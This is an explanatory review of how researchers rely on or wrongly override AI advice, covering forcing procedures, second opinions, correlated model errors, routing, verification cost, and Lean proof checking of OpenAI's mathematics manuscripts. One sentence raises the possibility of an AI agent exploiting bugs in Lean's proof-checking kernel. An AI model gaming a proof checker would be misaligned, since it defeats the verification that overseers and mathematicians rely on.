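| Evidence in the same window (Warren and colleagues) | 50% | No group without evidence | No group without evidence |
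| Single recommended treatment (Sivaraman and colleagues) | 32% | Up | Not reported separately |
| Devil's advocate (Ma and colleagues) | 90% | Down compared with the analyser, on a broader measure | Up compared with the recommender, on a broader measure |

For the other forms, we can only ask whether people's discernment would be good enough for a more accurate AI. The fact-checking participants declined 64.3% of wrong verdicts and 26.6% of right ones, so they were about 2.4 times as likely to decline a wrong one. To improve on an AI that is right 90% of the time by overriding it, they would need a ratio above nine. If their behaviour stayed the same and every refusal counted as an override, they would reject about six wrong verdicts and 24 right ones in every 100. Overriding at their current ratio would help only if the AI was right less than about 71% of the time. If they instead researched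 the verdicts they declined, they could still improve on the more accurate AI, but they would have to investigate about 30 verdicts to catch six errors.

Explanations that people can check look more promising because a good check can separate right answers from wrong ones much more reliably. Suppose a check flags 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 1% of right ones. A wrong answer is then 80 times as likely to be flagged as a right one, which is enough for the check to improve on an AI that is right up to about 98.8% of the time.

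People would have to keep checking, though. If each check takes ten minutes, a scientist will find an error about every 50 minutes of checking with an AI that is right 80% of the time, but only once in nearly 17 hours with one that is right 99% of the time. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so she should be more willing to accept the more accurate AI's answers unchecked. Their main experiment kept the AI's accuracy at 80%, so it can't show how quickly checking would decline as accuracy rose.

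A well-calibrated confidence score could reduce the checking a researcher has to do by directing her to the answers most likely to be wrong, and the evidence beside each answer could help her decide whether to override it. Warren and colleagues gave participants both a score and evidence, but the scores in their experiment were unrelated to accuracy. It is still unknown how much the combination helps when the scores are informative and the AI is nearly always right.

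## Which working procedures reduce one error without increasing the other?

No working procedure has yet reliably reduced one error without increasing the other. Making people think before they accept AI advice often keeps them from following wrong advice, but it also tends to make them reject correct advice more often, which does more harm the more often the AI is right. Letting people ask for a second opinion only when they want one looks more promising, though the evidence comes from 31 crowd workers. The trial closest to scientific work involved doctors.

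### Recording a judgement first

The sequential design used in many experiments can also serve as a working rule. A researcher writes down her own answer, and how sure she is of it, before she looks at the AI's. This is meant to keep the AI's answer from influencing her initial judgment.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors who diagnosed each case before seeing an AI's analysis with doctors who saw the analysis first. The 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, spent an hour diagnosing written cases with a system built on GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, reasoning and proposed next steps.

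Doctors who judged first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The three-point difference may be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps alone. Judging first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the AI-first group. That difference was significant only when the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, which raised the judge-first time to 723 seconds.

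The trial therefore provides no evidence that judging first improves decisions. Everett and colleagues didn't analyze good and bad advice separately, so we can't tell whether judging first changed the balance between the two errors.

The researchers found a problem with showing one's own answer to the AI. Doctors who made their own diagnoses first then pasted them into the system along with the case. The system was told to analyse each case independently, but its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 14 of 29 sampled cases. When the AI went first, this happened in one of 29. A researcher who records her own hypothesis should therefore keep it out of the prompt.

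A written first answer is useful even if it doesn't improve the decision. With enough of them, a laboratory can calculate its members' relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

### Making people think before they accept

Answering before seeing the advice is one form of cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared it with two others. One showed the advice only when participants clicked for it, and the other made them wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately.

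The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people with a forcing procedure followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the advice immediately. Those with a forcing procedure also found the right ingredient more often (27% compared with 8%), but people with no AI found it 49% of the time. The three forcing procedures did not differ significantly from one another.

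Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 57% with forcing and 56% without. Buçinca and colleagues don't report wrong overrides, but we can estimate them from the other figures. A quarter of the advice was wrong, so when the AI was right, participants must have picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. Forcing therefore made participants lose nearly as many right answers when the AI was right as they gained when it was wrong.

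A 30-second wait matters little when a scientist is choosing a hypothesis, but waiting that long for each cell would add 50 minutes to labelling 100 cells. Participants also found the forcing procedures more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Mostly, people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited.

Later experiments have had mixed results. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 crowd workers answered questions, saw language model advice that was right half the time, and answered again. In one version, the model argued for an answer without stating it, so participants had to work it out. On law school admission questions, they resisted wrong advice 63% of the time, up from 44% with ordinary advice. They also followed right advice less often (58% compared with 66%), though that drop may be due to chance. When estimating quantities,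 they resisted wrong advice more often (43% compared with 15%) but followed right advice less often (67% compared with 91%).

A plain reminder to verify the answer did better on the law questions. Participants resisted wrong advice more often (56%) and followed right advice slightly more often (71%), and the combined improvement was statistically significant. The reminder produced no such improvement on the estimation task.

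*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing procedures did not reduce bias from AI advice in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. But *First Impressions* (2026) cites another experiment in which guided reflection, together with explanations, reduced over-reliance and made diabetes predictions more accurate.

### Asking for a second opinion

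In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), crowd workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right about 15 of them. In the first of three experiments, with 428 participants, some also saw another crowd worker's opinion of each review. When this second opinion usually agreed with the AI, wrong adherence fell by 12 percentage points and wrong overrides rose by six. When it disagreed with the AI more often, both changes were larger. Accuracy did not change significantly in any group. In the second experiment, results were similar whether participants thought the second opinion came from a person or another AI.

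Participants seem to have reacted to the disagreement without working out who was right. When the second opinion contradicted the AI, they relied on the AI less, and the drop was similar whether the AI was right or wrong. More than half of these contradictions were mistaken. Even the people who usually agreed with the AI disputed 18% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Over the 20 reviews, that is about 2.7 mistaken objections and two justified ones. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same rates would have produced 16 mistaken objections and four justified ones per 100 reviews.

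In the third experiment, participants saw a second opinion only if they asked for it, and most never did. Some could ask for the opinion of someone who usually agreed with the AI, and 31 of them did so at least once. These 31 followed wrong AI advice 47% of the time, compared with 61% for similar participants who did not have this option. They did not override correct advice significantly more often. Participants who asked for second opinions did so slightly more often when the AI was wrong, which may be why the option helped.

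But these 31 people chose to ask, and matching them on age, education and similar traits can't remove every difference. Among everyone who had the option, including those who never used it, wrong overrides increased. Having the option did not measurably lengthen decisions, but decisions did take longer when people were always shown a second opinion and it often contradicted the AI. In a laboratory, asking only when in doubt would also save colleagues' time.

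### How doubt can lower accuracy

The exact figures from the first experiment show why a procedure that makes people more doubtful can backfire. With second opinions that usually agreed with the AI, participants followed wrong advice 11.97 points less often and rejected right advice 6.10 points more often. If these changes stayed the same whatever the AI's accuracy, the effect would be:

- Change in accuracy = 11.97% × share of advice that is wrong − 6.10% × share that is right

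| AI accuracy | Errors avoided per 100 decisions | Right answers lost per 100 decisions | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.0 | 3.1 | +2.9 |
| 66% | 4.1 | 4.0 | About 0 |
| 75% | 3.0 | 4.6 | −1.6 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 5.5 | −4.3 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 6.0 | −5.9 |

Second opinions raised people's doubts about wrong advice twice as much as their doubts about right advice. With a 90% accurate AI, that ratio would have to be nine to one to break even. The losses in the last two rows may be overestimated, since people might take objections less seriously once they learned that the AI was nearly always right. A researcher can also avoid the loss by investigating an objection before overriding the AI.

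### Why a second AI may add little

A second AI is cheaper to ask than a colleague, but it can catch an error only if it doesn't make the same one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two AIs accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each one accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors:

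- Both accept = p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)) × √(p₂ × (1 − p₂))

The more two AIs' errors overlap, the fewer of the first AI's errors the second will catch, and it will catch none if they make exactly the same ones. Suppose one AI accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. Out of 1,000 false claims, both will accept five if their errors are unrelated, but 50 if the second AI makes only mistakes that the first also makes. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, both will accept 21.

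Choosing a second model from a different family helps surprisingly little. Gorbett and colleagues also judged 15 models by their internal activity instead of their answers. Errors correlated less between families (0.26) than within them (0.36), yet both models in pairs from different families still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. When the researchers read the activity another way, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs.

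Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

- Independent votes = number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation)

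Kohli's panel of nine models was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39)). When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges who all agreed would have been right 99.99% of the time.

Voting among models has shown similar limits in other subjects. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no vote among them could have produced a right answer to those problems. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Using better models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more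 accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

People's errors overlap less than language models' errors do, which is a reason to ask a colleague instead of a second model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

Agreement among AIs is also persuasive. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave crowd workers advice from one, three or five simple AIs. Each AI was right 70% of the time, and the researchers chose AIs that often differed on individual cases. Workers made more accurate decisions with three AIs than with one on two of the three tasks, but they did not do significantly better with five than with one on any task.

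On one task, participants guessed whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. When they were wrong and most of a three-member panel was right, they switched to the panel's answer 90% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 46% if it was split. But when they were right and most of the panel was wrong, they kept their answer only 21% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 60% if it was split. A scientist who gets the same wrong answer from three language models could easily be misled too.

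### Training people on where the AI fails

A laboratory could train a researcher by giving her cases with known answers, letting her decide with the AI's help, and then showing her the correct answers. She would sort the AI's errors by type and test what she had learned on new cases. This can work only if the errors follow a pattern.

Suppose a tool labels 1,000 cells. It assigns 950 to common types, about ten of them wrongly, and 50 to a rare type, 25 of them wrongly. A biologist who knows these error rates can check the 50 rare labels and find 25 of the roughly 35 errors. If she checked 50 labels at random, she would find about two.

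The training has to include enough failures for trainees to notice the pattern. But if it consists mostly of failures, it could cause the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found, and so increase wrong overrides. The laboratory should therefore tell trainees the AI's real error rate and test them on cases where it is right as often as in ordinary use.

Evidence on this question is limited. Lu and colleagues cite experiments in which training people before they used an AI reduced inappropriate reliance, but add that some training programmes helped only certain people. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) studied learners who could ask a language model for help, and gave them either a reward or feedback meant to make them reflect on their own thinking. The reward cut the odds of asking for help with an item by 61%, and the feedback cut them by 40%, though the feedback result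 was just short of statistical significance. These figures show that learners used the AI less, but not that they got better at recognising its mistakes.

### Do the effects last?

Nobody seems to know whether these procedures keep working with repeated use. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, the typical participant finished in about three minutes. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment took 15 minutes on average, and the doctors' trial took an hour. None of these studies tested people again later. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* warns that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every time. A rule that researchers record their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice could fail in the same way if busy researchers started writing down the first answer that came to mind.

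No controlled trial of these procedures with researchers doing scientific tasks appears to have been published by early December 2026. Scientists might do better than crowd workers because they are more likely to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong AI answer. They might do worse if a rule to doubt the AI gives them another reason to keep a favourite hypothesis.

### The PAUSE protocol

The most detailed procedure designed for research appears in *The Socratic PAUSE* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, November 2026). It aims to limit what the paper calls verification debt, the checking that researchers have yet to do on AI contributions they have already built on. For example, a laboratory might choose its next measurement because of a mechanism that an AI suggested, then mention the mechanism in an abstract, without anyone checking it.

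The protocol lets researchers explore ideas with an AI freely and asks them to stop at four decision gates:

- when they pick one of several brainstormed hypotheses to pursue
- when they are about to try out a method
- when they start to treat a result as support for a claim
- when they write that claim into a paper, thesis or funding proposal

They should also pause whenever several conclusions depend on an unchecked assumption, or when an AI's contribution goes beyond their expertise.

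Co-Scientist's suggestion that DNMT1 inhibitors might stop liver fibrosis would have come up at the first gate. Peltz's group did not use PAUSE, but it could have applied the five steps like this:

| Step | Applied to the DNMT1 suggestion |
|---|---|
| **P**in down the claim | State that a DNMT1 inhibitor will reduce scarring in miniature human livers at a dose that doesn't harm the cells |
| **A**sk and challenge | Ask what would change the decision, such as signs that the drug reduces scarring only by killing cells |
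| **U**ncover assumptions and alternatives | Ask whether the claim assumes that scar-forming cells are more sensitive to the drug than healthy ones |
| **S**crutinise the evidence | Read the papers behind the suggestion and look for data on toxicity |
| **E**xercise judgement | Choose one of four outcomes and record the reason |

The four outcomes would mean different things for the experiment:

- **Accept:** test the drug, without yet calling it a promising treatment.
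- **Revise:** narrow the claim, for instance to a lower dose, and examine it again.
- **Reject:** drop the idea and record why, so that it doesn't come back unnoticed.
- **Defer:** wait for a specific piece of evidence, such as a small toxicity test, and record when to look at the idea again.

The record also lists the claim, its intended use, the checks and any open questions. A laboratory can link its records to see which later claims depend on something nobody has checked.

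The group might have accepted the DNMT1 suggestion for testing even after a careful pause, because it learned that the drug was toxic only by running the experiment.

PAUSE is a proposal, and nobody has yet published a trial of it. Celik and Al-Hashimi warn that it could become a formality if researchers complete the steps without really checking anything or ask the AI to justify its own idea. They suggest testing it with researchers at different career stages against unrestricted AI use, a general checklist and a delay of the same length. The comparison with a delay is important because a 30-second wait did about as well as the other forcing procedures in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment.

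The proposed trial would plant false premises, unsupported citations and poorly supported AI recommendations, then count how many the researchers carried forward. Celik and Al-Hashimi also suggest studying decision records from real projects to see whether people complete deferred checks and when they skip the pause. Independent experts would judge whether the decisions were defensible, and longer studies would test whether researchers become better at judging for themselves or more dependent on AI.

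The trial would have to include sound AI suggestions as well as planted errors to measure how often participants wrongly reject good advice. If it counted only planted errors, a researcher who rejected everything would get a perfect score. It should also track whether deferred suggestions are ever checked, because a good hypothesis that nobody checks is lost as surely as a rejected one.

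## When should AI advice be checked independently, and who should require it?

Researchers should check AI advice when the expected loss from a mistake outweighs the resources needed for the check. Journals, funders and employers have a reason to require a check when other people would bear most of that loss. Their current rules mostly aim to prevent researchers from following incorrect advice, and nobody seems to have tested whether the rules make this less common.

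### What a check is worth

Three numbers set the most that a researcher should spend on a check:

- Value of a check = chance that the advice is wrong × loss from acting on it × share of errors the check catches

Suppose an AI recommends a drug target that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a wrong target would waste 200 hours of work. The expected loss is 10 hours, so a check that would certainly catch the error is worth up to 10 hours. A check that catches 80% of errors is worth up to 8 hours.

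*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to choosing between two checks. A better check is worth the extra time only if the additional errors it catches would have wasted more time than that. For the drug target, a check that catches 95% of errors instead of 80% is worth up to 1.5 extra hours.

The formula leaves out false alarms. Suppose the 80% check also rejects 2% of good targets, and each good target lost sets the laboratory back the equivalent of 300 hours. False alarms then waste an average of 95% × 2% × 300, or 5.7 hours per recommendation, which reduces the value of the check from 8 hours to 2.3.

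Checks matter more when results build on each other. Suppose each step of a project introduces an error 2% of the time, and every later step inherits it. Without checks, the chance of an error is 18% after 10 steps and 64% after 50. If researchers check the earlier work before each step and catch half of the inherited errors, the chance levels off at about 4%. Even perfect checks of earlier work would leave a 2% chance of an error in the newest step.

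A laboratory that can't do every worthwhile check should start where checking removes the most errors, which isn't always where the AI is wrong most often, because the checker can be wrong too. Suppose an AI mislabels 30% of rare cells, and an expert who relabels them is wrong 25% of the time. Checking 100 rare cells then removes five errors on average. If the AI mislabels 10% of common cells and the expert only 1%, checking 100 common cells removes nine. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) shows that when all checks cost the same, the best use of a fixed budget is to check the cases with the largest expected gain first.

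### When to accept, check or reject

A researcher can also reject a suggestion without checking it. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best policy has two thresholds if a score that takes little effort to obtain gives the true probability that an answer is right. Under this policy, the researcher accepts answers above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and runs a check that takes more effort on those in between.

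Suppose a check takes 10 hours and is always right. Pursuing a false hypothesis wastes 200 hours, and dropping a true one is as bad as wasting 500.

| Chance that the hypothesis is true | Expected loss if she pursues it unchecked | Expected loss if she drops it unchecked | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 4 hours | 490 hours | Pursue |
| 60% | 80 hours | 300 hours | Check |
| 10% | 180 hours | 50 hours | Check |
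| 1% | 198 hours | 5 hours | Drop |

The researcher's thresholds are 95% for pursuing a hypothesis and 2% for dropping it. She needs to be surer before dropping one because dropping a true hypothesis is worse than pursuing a false one.

Kiyani and colleagues tested a version of this policy on small Sudoku puzzles, where a language model proposed one digit at a time. The model solved 44.2% of the puzzles when every digit was thoroughly checked, which took 5.32 checks per puzzle. It solved 43.1% with 2.87 thorough checks under the selective policy, and 33.6% with the quick score alone. Selective checking saved less on the hardest mathematics problems they used, because the quick scores were less decisive. The model solved 60% of those problems with two thorough checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 checks. The researchers treated the thorough check as always right, but human experts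 can make mistakes.

### Testing a sample of what the AI rejects

A laboratory that never tests the hypotheses an AI rejects can't find out whether the rejections are right. Kiyani and colleagues' method therefore sends a few confident acceptances and rejections, chosen at random, to the expensive check. Otherwise, a policy could keep making the same mistake because there would be no feedback to correct it.

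In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, the AI rejected 820, of which ten were true. If the laboratory tests 30 of the 820 at random, there is a 69% chance that it finds none of the ten. Each test has only about a 1.2% chance of finding a true hypothesis, so random testing is a worthwhile way to find wrongly rejected hypotheses only if a discovery is worth more than 82 tests.

A random sample is more useful for revealing that an AI is much worse than the laboratory thinks. If 10% of the rejected hypotheses were true, 30 tests would find at least one 96% of the time. If the tests find none, the laboratory can be 95% confident that no more than about 10% are true. With 100 tests, that limit falls to about 3%. (This assumes that the tests recognise a true hypothesis when they meet one.)

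The scientists shouldn't pick the rejected hypotheses they like best, since the results would then reflect their own judgement as well as the AI's. They can test a larger share of some groups if they record each hypothesis's chance of selection. Suppose 100 of the 820 hypotheses only just missed the AI's threshold, and the laboratory tests 20 of these and ten of the other 720, all chosen at random. If two of the 20 turn out to be true, that suggests about ten of the 100 are true, since each one tested represents five.

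### When to let the AI's answer stand

Routing means deciding in advance which cases the AI settles alone and which go to a person. An alternative is to show a person the AI's advice in every case. For example, a laboratory biologist with 200 labels to assign might see the AI's answer before deciding each one. Routing can work better because people often override good advice.

| AI's confidence | Labels | Right if the AI decides | Right if the biologist decides |
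|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 140 | 133 | 119 |
| 60% | 60 | 36 | 42 |
| Total | 200 | 169 | 161 |

If the laboratory accepts the AI's high-confidence labels and sends the other cases to the biologist, it gets 175 right answers, more than either gets alone. The laboratory should set the threshold at the confidence level where the AI and the biologist are equally accurate. It needs cases with known answers to find that level.

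The best evidence for routing comes from an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026). Participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true and judged the statement themselves. When the AI was confident, they did significantly worse than the AI alone, mostly because they overrated their own information. The researchers predicted that the best policy would be to automate these cases and leave the uncertain ones to people, and a second experiment confirmed this.

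Showing people the AI's estimate added almost nothing when they decided only the uncertain cases. It did help when they had to decide every case, and a simple three-level signal worked about as well there as an exact probability. A laboratory that must keep a person in charge of every decision should therefore still show the advice, but one that can automate some decisions may gain little by showing it on the rest.

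Routing cases between people and AI helps less as the AI improves. The experiment used GPT-4o, but Agarwal and colleagues also estimated results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026. With that model, they estimated that the best policy would still send a substantial share of cases to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of people who double-count information they share with an AI. If the overlap is large, the AI does better alone than with the person as soon as it is the more accurate of the two.

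Routing also fails when the AI's confidence doesn't indicate where it is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, routing by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have reached 77.8%. The AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, which made those questions hard to identify. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that routing gave the highest accuracy on one task. But the researchers calculated this from answers that participants had given under another condition, and they point out that routing would still miss confident errors.

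People may also behave differently when they know that an AI has passed a case to them. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) had 259 American clinicians treat patients with acute respiratory failure in written cases. An AI estimated the chance of each of three possible causes. For some clinicians, the system withheld its wrong predictions and displayed a message saying that it deferred to the clinician.

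| On conditions where the AI was usually wrong | No AI | AI's prediction shown | AI's prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments (share of patients without the condition) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments (share of patients with the condition) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding bad advice stopped the rise in unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still missed more necessary ones than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a lack of AI advice to mean that the condition was absent, even though all of them had confirmed that it did not mean this. A scientist might similarly read "no verdict" on a hypothesis as a mild rejection and drop a good idea. Deciding which advice to withhold was also easier in the experiment than it is in practice, because the researchers used the true diagnoses.

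None of these experiments tested scientists at work. Routing should suit data labelling best, because a laboratory can collect enough known answers to set a threshold. A laboratory may have to wait years for the answers it would need to do the same for new hypotheses.

### Mathematics as the case of cheap, strong checks

Researchers have little reason to leave AI advice unchecked when a computer can do most of the checking. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematics problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

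OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 others, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), a Chinese news report.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. A mathematician writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, so an overlooked sign error would make the proof fail.

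This check used to take an enormous amount of work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took around 20 years of human work (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says that ordinary mathematicians can now formalise their own papers with a subscription to a leading AI model. By the cost rule, this check is now worthwhile for many ordinary theorems, when it once made sense only for a few famous ones.

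A computer can't check whether a formal statement says what the mathematician meant. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of a statement that resembles Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the same claim about all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, although nobody could prove it. A wrong statement that can be proved is more dangerous, because Lean would approve both the statement and its proof.

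In OpenAI's release, about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main result. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main result. A reader who assumed that it did would be mistaken in these cases.

Someone who knows Lean can usually compare a formal statement with the paper quickly. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an earlier OpenAI release that listed 12 formal statements, so a reader could check those instead of 249 pages. The list also gave the axioms behind each result, which matters because a proof's conclusion depends on its assumptions. Other statements are much harder to read because they rely on many definitions, which take up about 5,600 lines in a formal proof of the classification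 of finite simple groups.

The checking software can also contain errors. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models helped people find several bugs in Lean's kernel and similar programs in 2026, though he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being told to. Lean's developers recommend running a proof through several independent checkers, since two programs are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a formally verified checker, which mathematicians used in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

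Without a formal proof, mathematicians still depend on experts to check whether a result is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Experts then judged at least five to be probably correct but found a mistake in one that OpenAI had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

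But a lack of Lean code isn't a reason to reject a paper. Around 400 of the 722 manuscripts had none, and by mid-November OpenAI had withdrawn only three of them. There may be more errors that nobody has found, but a mathematician who dismissed all 400 would probably have discarded many correct results. Treating them as unconfirmed until someone checks them avoids both rejecting correct results and relying on wrong ones.

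### When a check takes months

In most sciences, the strong check is an experiment. When pursuing a false hypothesis would waste 200 hours and dropping a true one would lose 500, no check that takes more than about 143 hours is worthwhile. A scientist who faces a longer check should pursue the hypothesis if its chance of being true is above 29% and otherwise drop it. At 29%, both choices have the same expected loss of 143 hours. A six-month check can still be worthwhile if a mistake would waste several years.

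Checks that require many resources also limit how much a field gains from more AI advice. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical analysis of AI discovery, finds that when checking ideas takes far more resources than generating them, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how many ideas people can check. If a laboratory can run ten experiments a year, an AI that proposes 1,000 hypotheses instead of 100 helps only if someone can pick a better ten to test.

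A cheap partial check can come first, such as a search for known compounds in the A-Lab's case or a small toxicity test in the liver study. Either could have ruled out a bad hypothesis, though neither would have confirmed one. A crude first test may also reject good ideas, so the random sample should include hypotheses that failed it.

How easily a decision can be reversed matters as well. Celik and Al-Hashimi recommend checking more thoroughly when the consequences are serious, the field is unfamiliar or the researcher can't easily change course. For example, discarding irreplaceable samples on an AI's advice needs far more checking than choosing which of two cell cultures to start first.

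### What current rules require

Most rules for researchers ask for disclosure and make people responsible for what the AI produced. Few specify a check.

| Rule | What it requires | Which error it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, recommendations for medical journals | Authors disclose their use of AI and review its output, and reviewers ask the journal before using AI | Wrong adherence |
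| US National Institutes of Health, policy on grant review since 2023 | Reviewers don't use generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques | Prevents wrong adherence, but also correct adherence |
| ICLR, a leading AI conference, policy for 2026 | Authors and reviewers disclose their use of language models and answer for the content | Wrong adherence |
| European Commission, guidelines on generative AI in research, first issued in 2024 | Researchers stay responsible for results, use AI openly and avoid relying on it substantially in peer review (not binding) | Wrong adherence |

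None of these rules deals directly with people wrongly rejecting AI advice. A reviewer who ignores a correct AI warning about a flawed proof breaks none of them, and neither does a laboratory that discards every AI hypothesis unread. The ban on AI in grant review exists largely to keep applications confidential, which is a good reason however accurate the AI is. But the ban also prevents reviewers from using AI to catch mistakes, as the Google researchers did with the cryptography preprint.

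Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These people must also be able to interpret the output correctly and override it. Better interpretation could reduce both over-reliance and the rejection of correct output, but the article explicitly mentions only over-reliance.

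Article 14 of the EU AI Act seldom applies to a scientist choosing a hypothesis. The Act exempts AI systems that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't qualify for that exemption, but the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include choosing hypotheses or checking proofs. A hospital's diagnostic system may well fall under Article 14, so the article matters more for the clinicians in these experiments than for most scientists.

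No trial appears to have tested whether any of these rules changes how often researchers follow wrong advice or reject correct advice. The fabricated references in NeurIPS papers are a discouraging sign, because the authors were already responsible for their references. Disclosing AI use can help readers decide where to look for errors, but it doesn't replace checking the work.

### Who should require a check, and who should pay?

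A researcher may check AI advice too little because she spends the time on checking while other people bear much of the loss from an error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this by separating a worker's interests from those of her institution. Suppose an AI-written analysis has a 5% chance of a serious error, which would waste 20 hours of her time and 480 hours at laboratories that build on her paper. A perfect check would save her one hour on average, but it would save 25 hours across everyone affected, including her.

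The best argument for an outside requirement is that unchecked AI advice can harm people other than the researcher who relies on it, and this risk is greatest at publication. While a researcher is exploring ideas, a bad one mostly harms her own work, so her laboratory can usually let her decide whether to check. When she publishes a dataset, a theorem or a claim about a drug, others may rely on it, so a journal has good reason to ask what she checked.

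The company that produces AI advice can sometimes check it more easily than its readers can. A group of professional mathematicians criticised OpenAI's October release, objecting that nobody had asked for the work, and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with the company. 金融界 reports that OpenAI welcomed review and said it would correct or withdraw faulty papers. This still leaves outsiders to find many of the faults. OpenAI had told Scientific American, about an earlier result, that it took responsibility for correctness and met the standards expected of human mathematicians (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026). A journal could hold OpenAI to that by asking for Lean code that states the main theorem, and for the name of someone who has compared that statement with the paper.

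Requiring checks on all AI advice can easily take more time than it saves. Suppose a laboratory uses 1,000 AI labels, 2% of them are wrong, and each error takes an hour to fix later. The expected loss is 20 hours. Checking every label for two minutes would take about 33 hours, which would waste time even if it caught every error. Requiring checks only when the expected loss exceeds a threshold would avoid this, but would give researchers an incentive to underestimate the loss.

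Researchers may also complete the paperwork without checking anything, which Celik and Al-Hashimi warn could happen with their own PAUSE protocol. A declaration that "the authors reviewed all AI output" is easy to sign but nearly impossible to verify. A journal could ask for evidence that only a real check would produce, such as the passage that supports a citation, the error rate on a hand-labelled sample or the result of compiling a proof. Celik and Al-Hashimi also argue that institutions should recognise checking as research work that deserves time.

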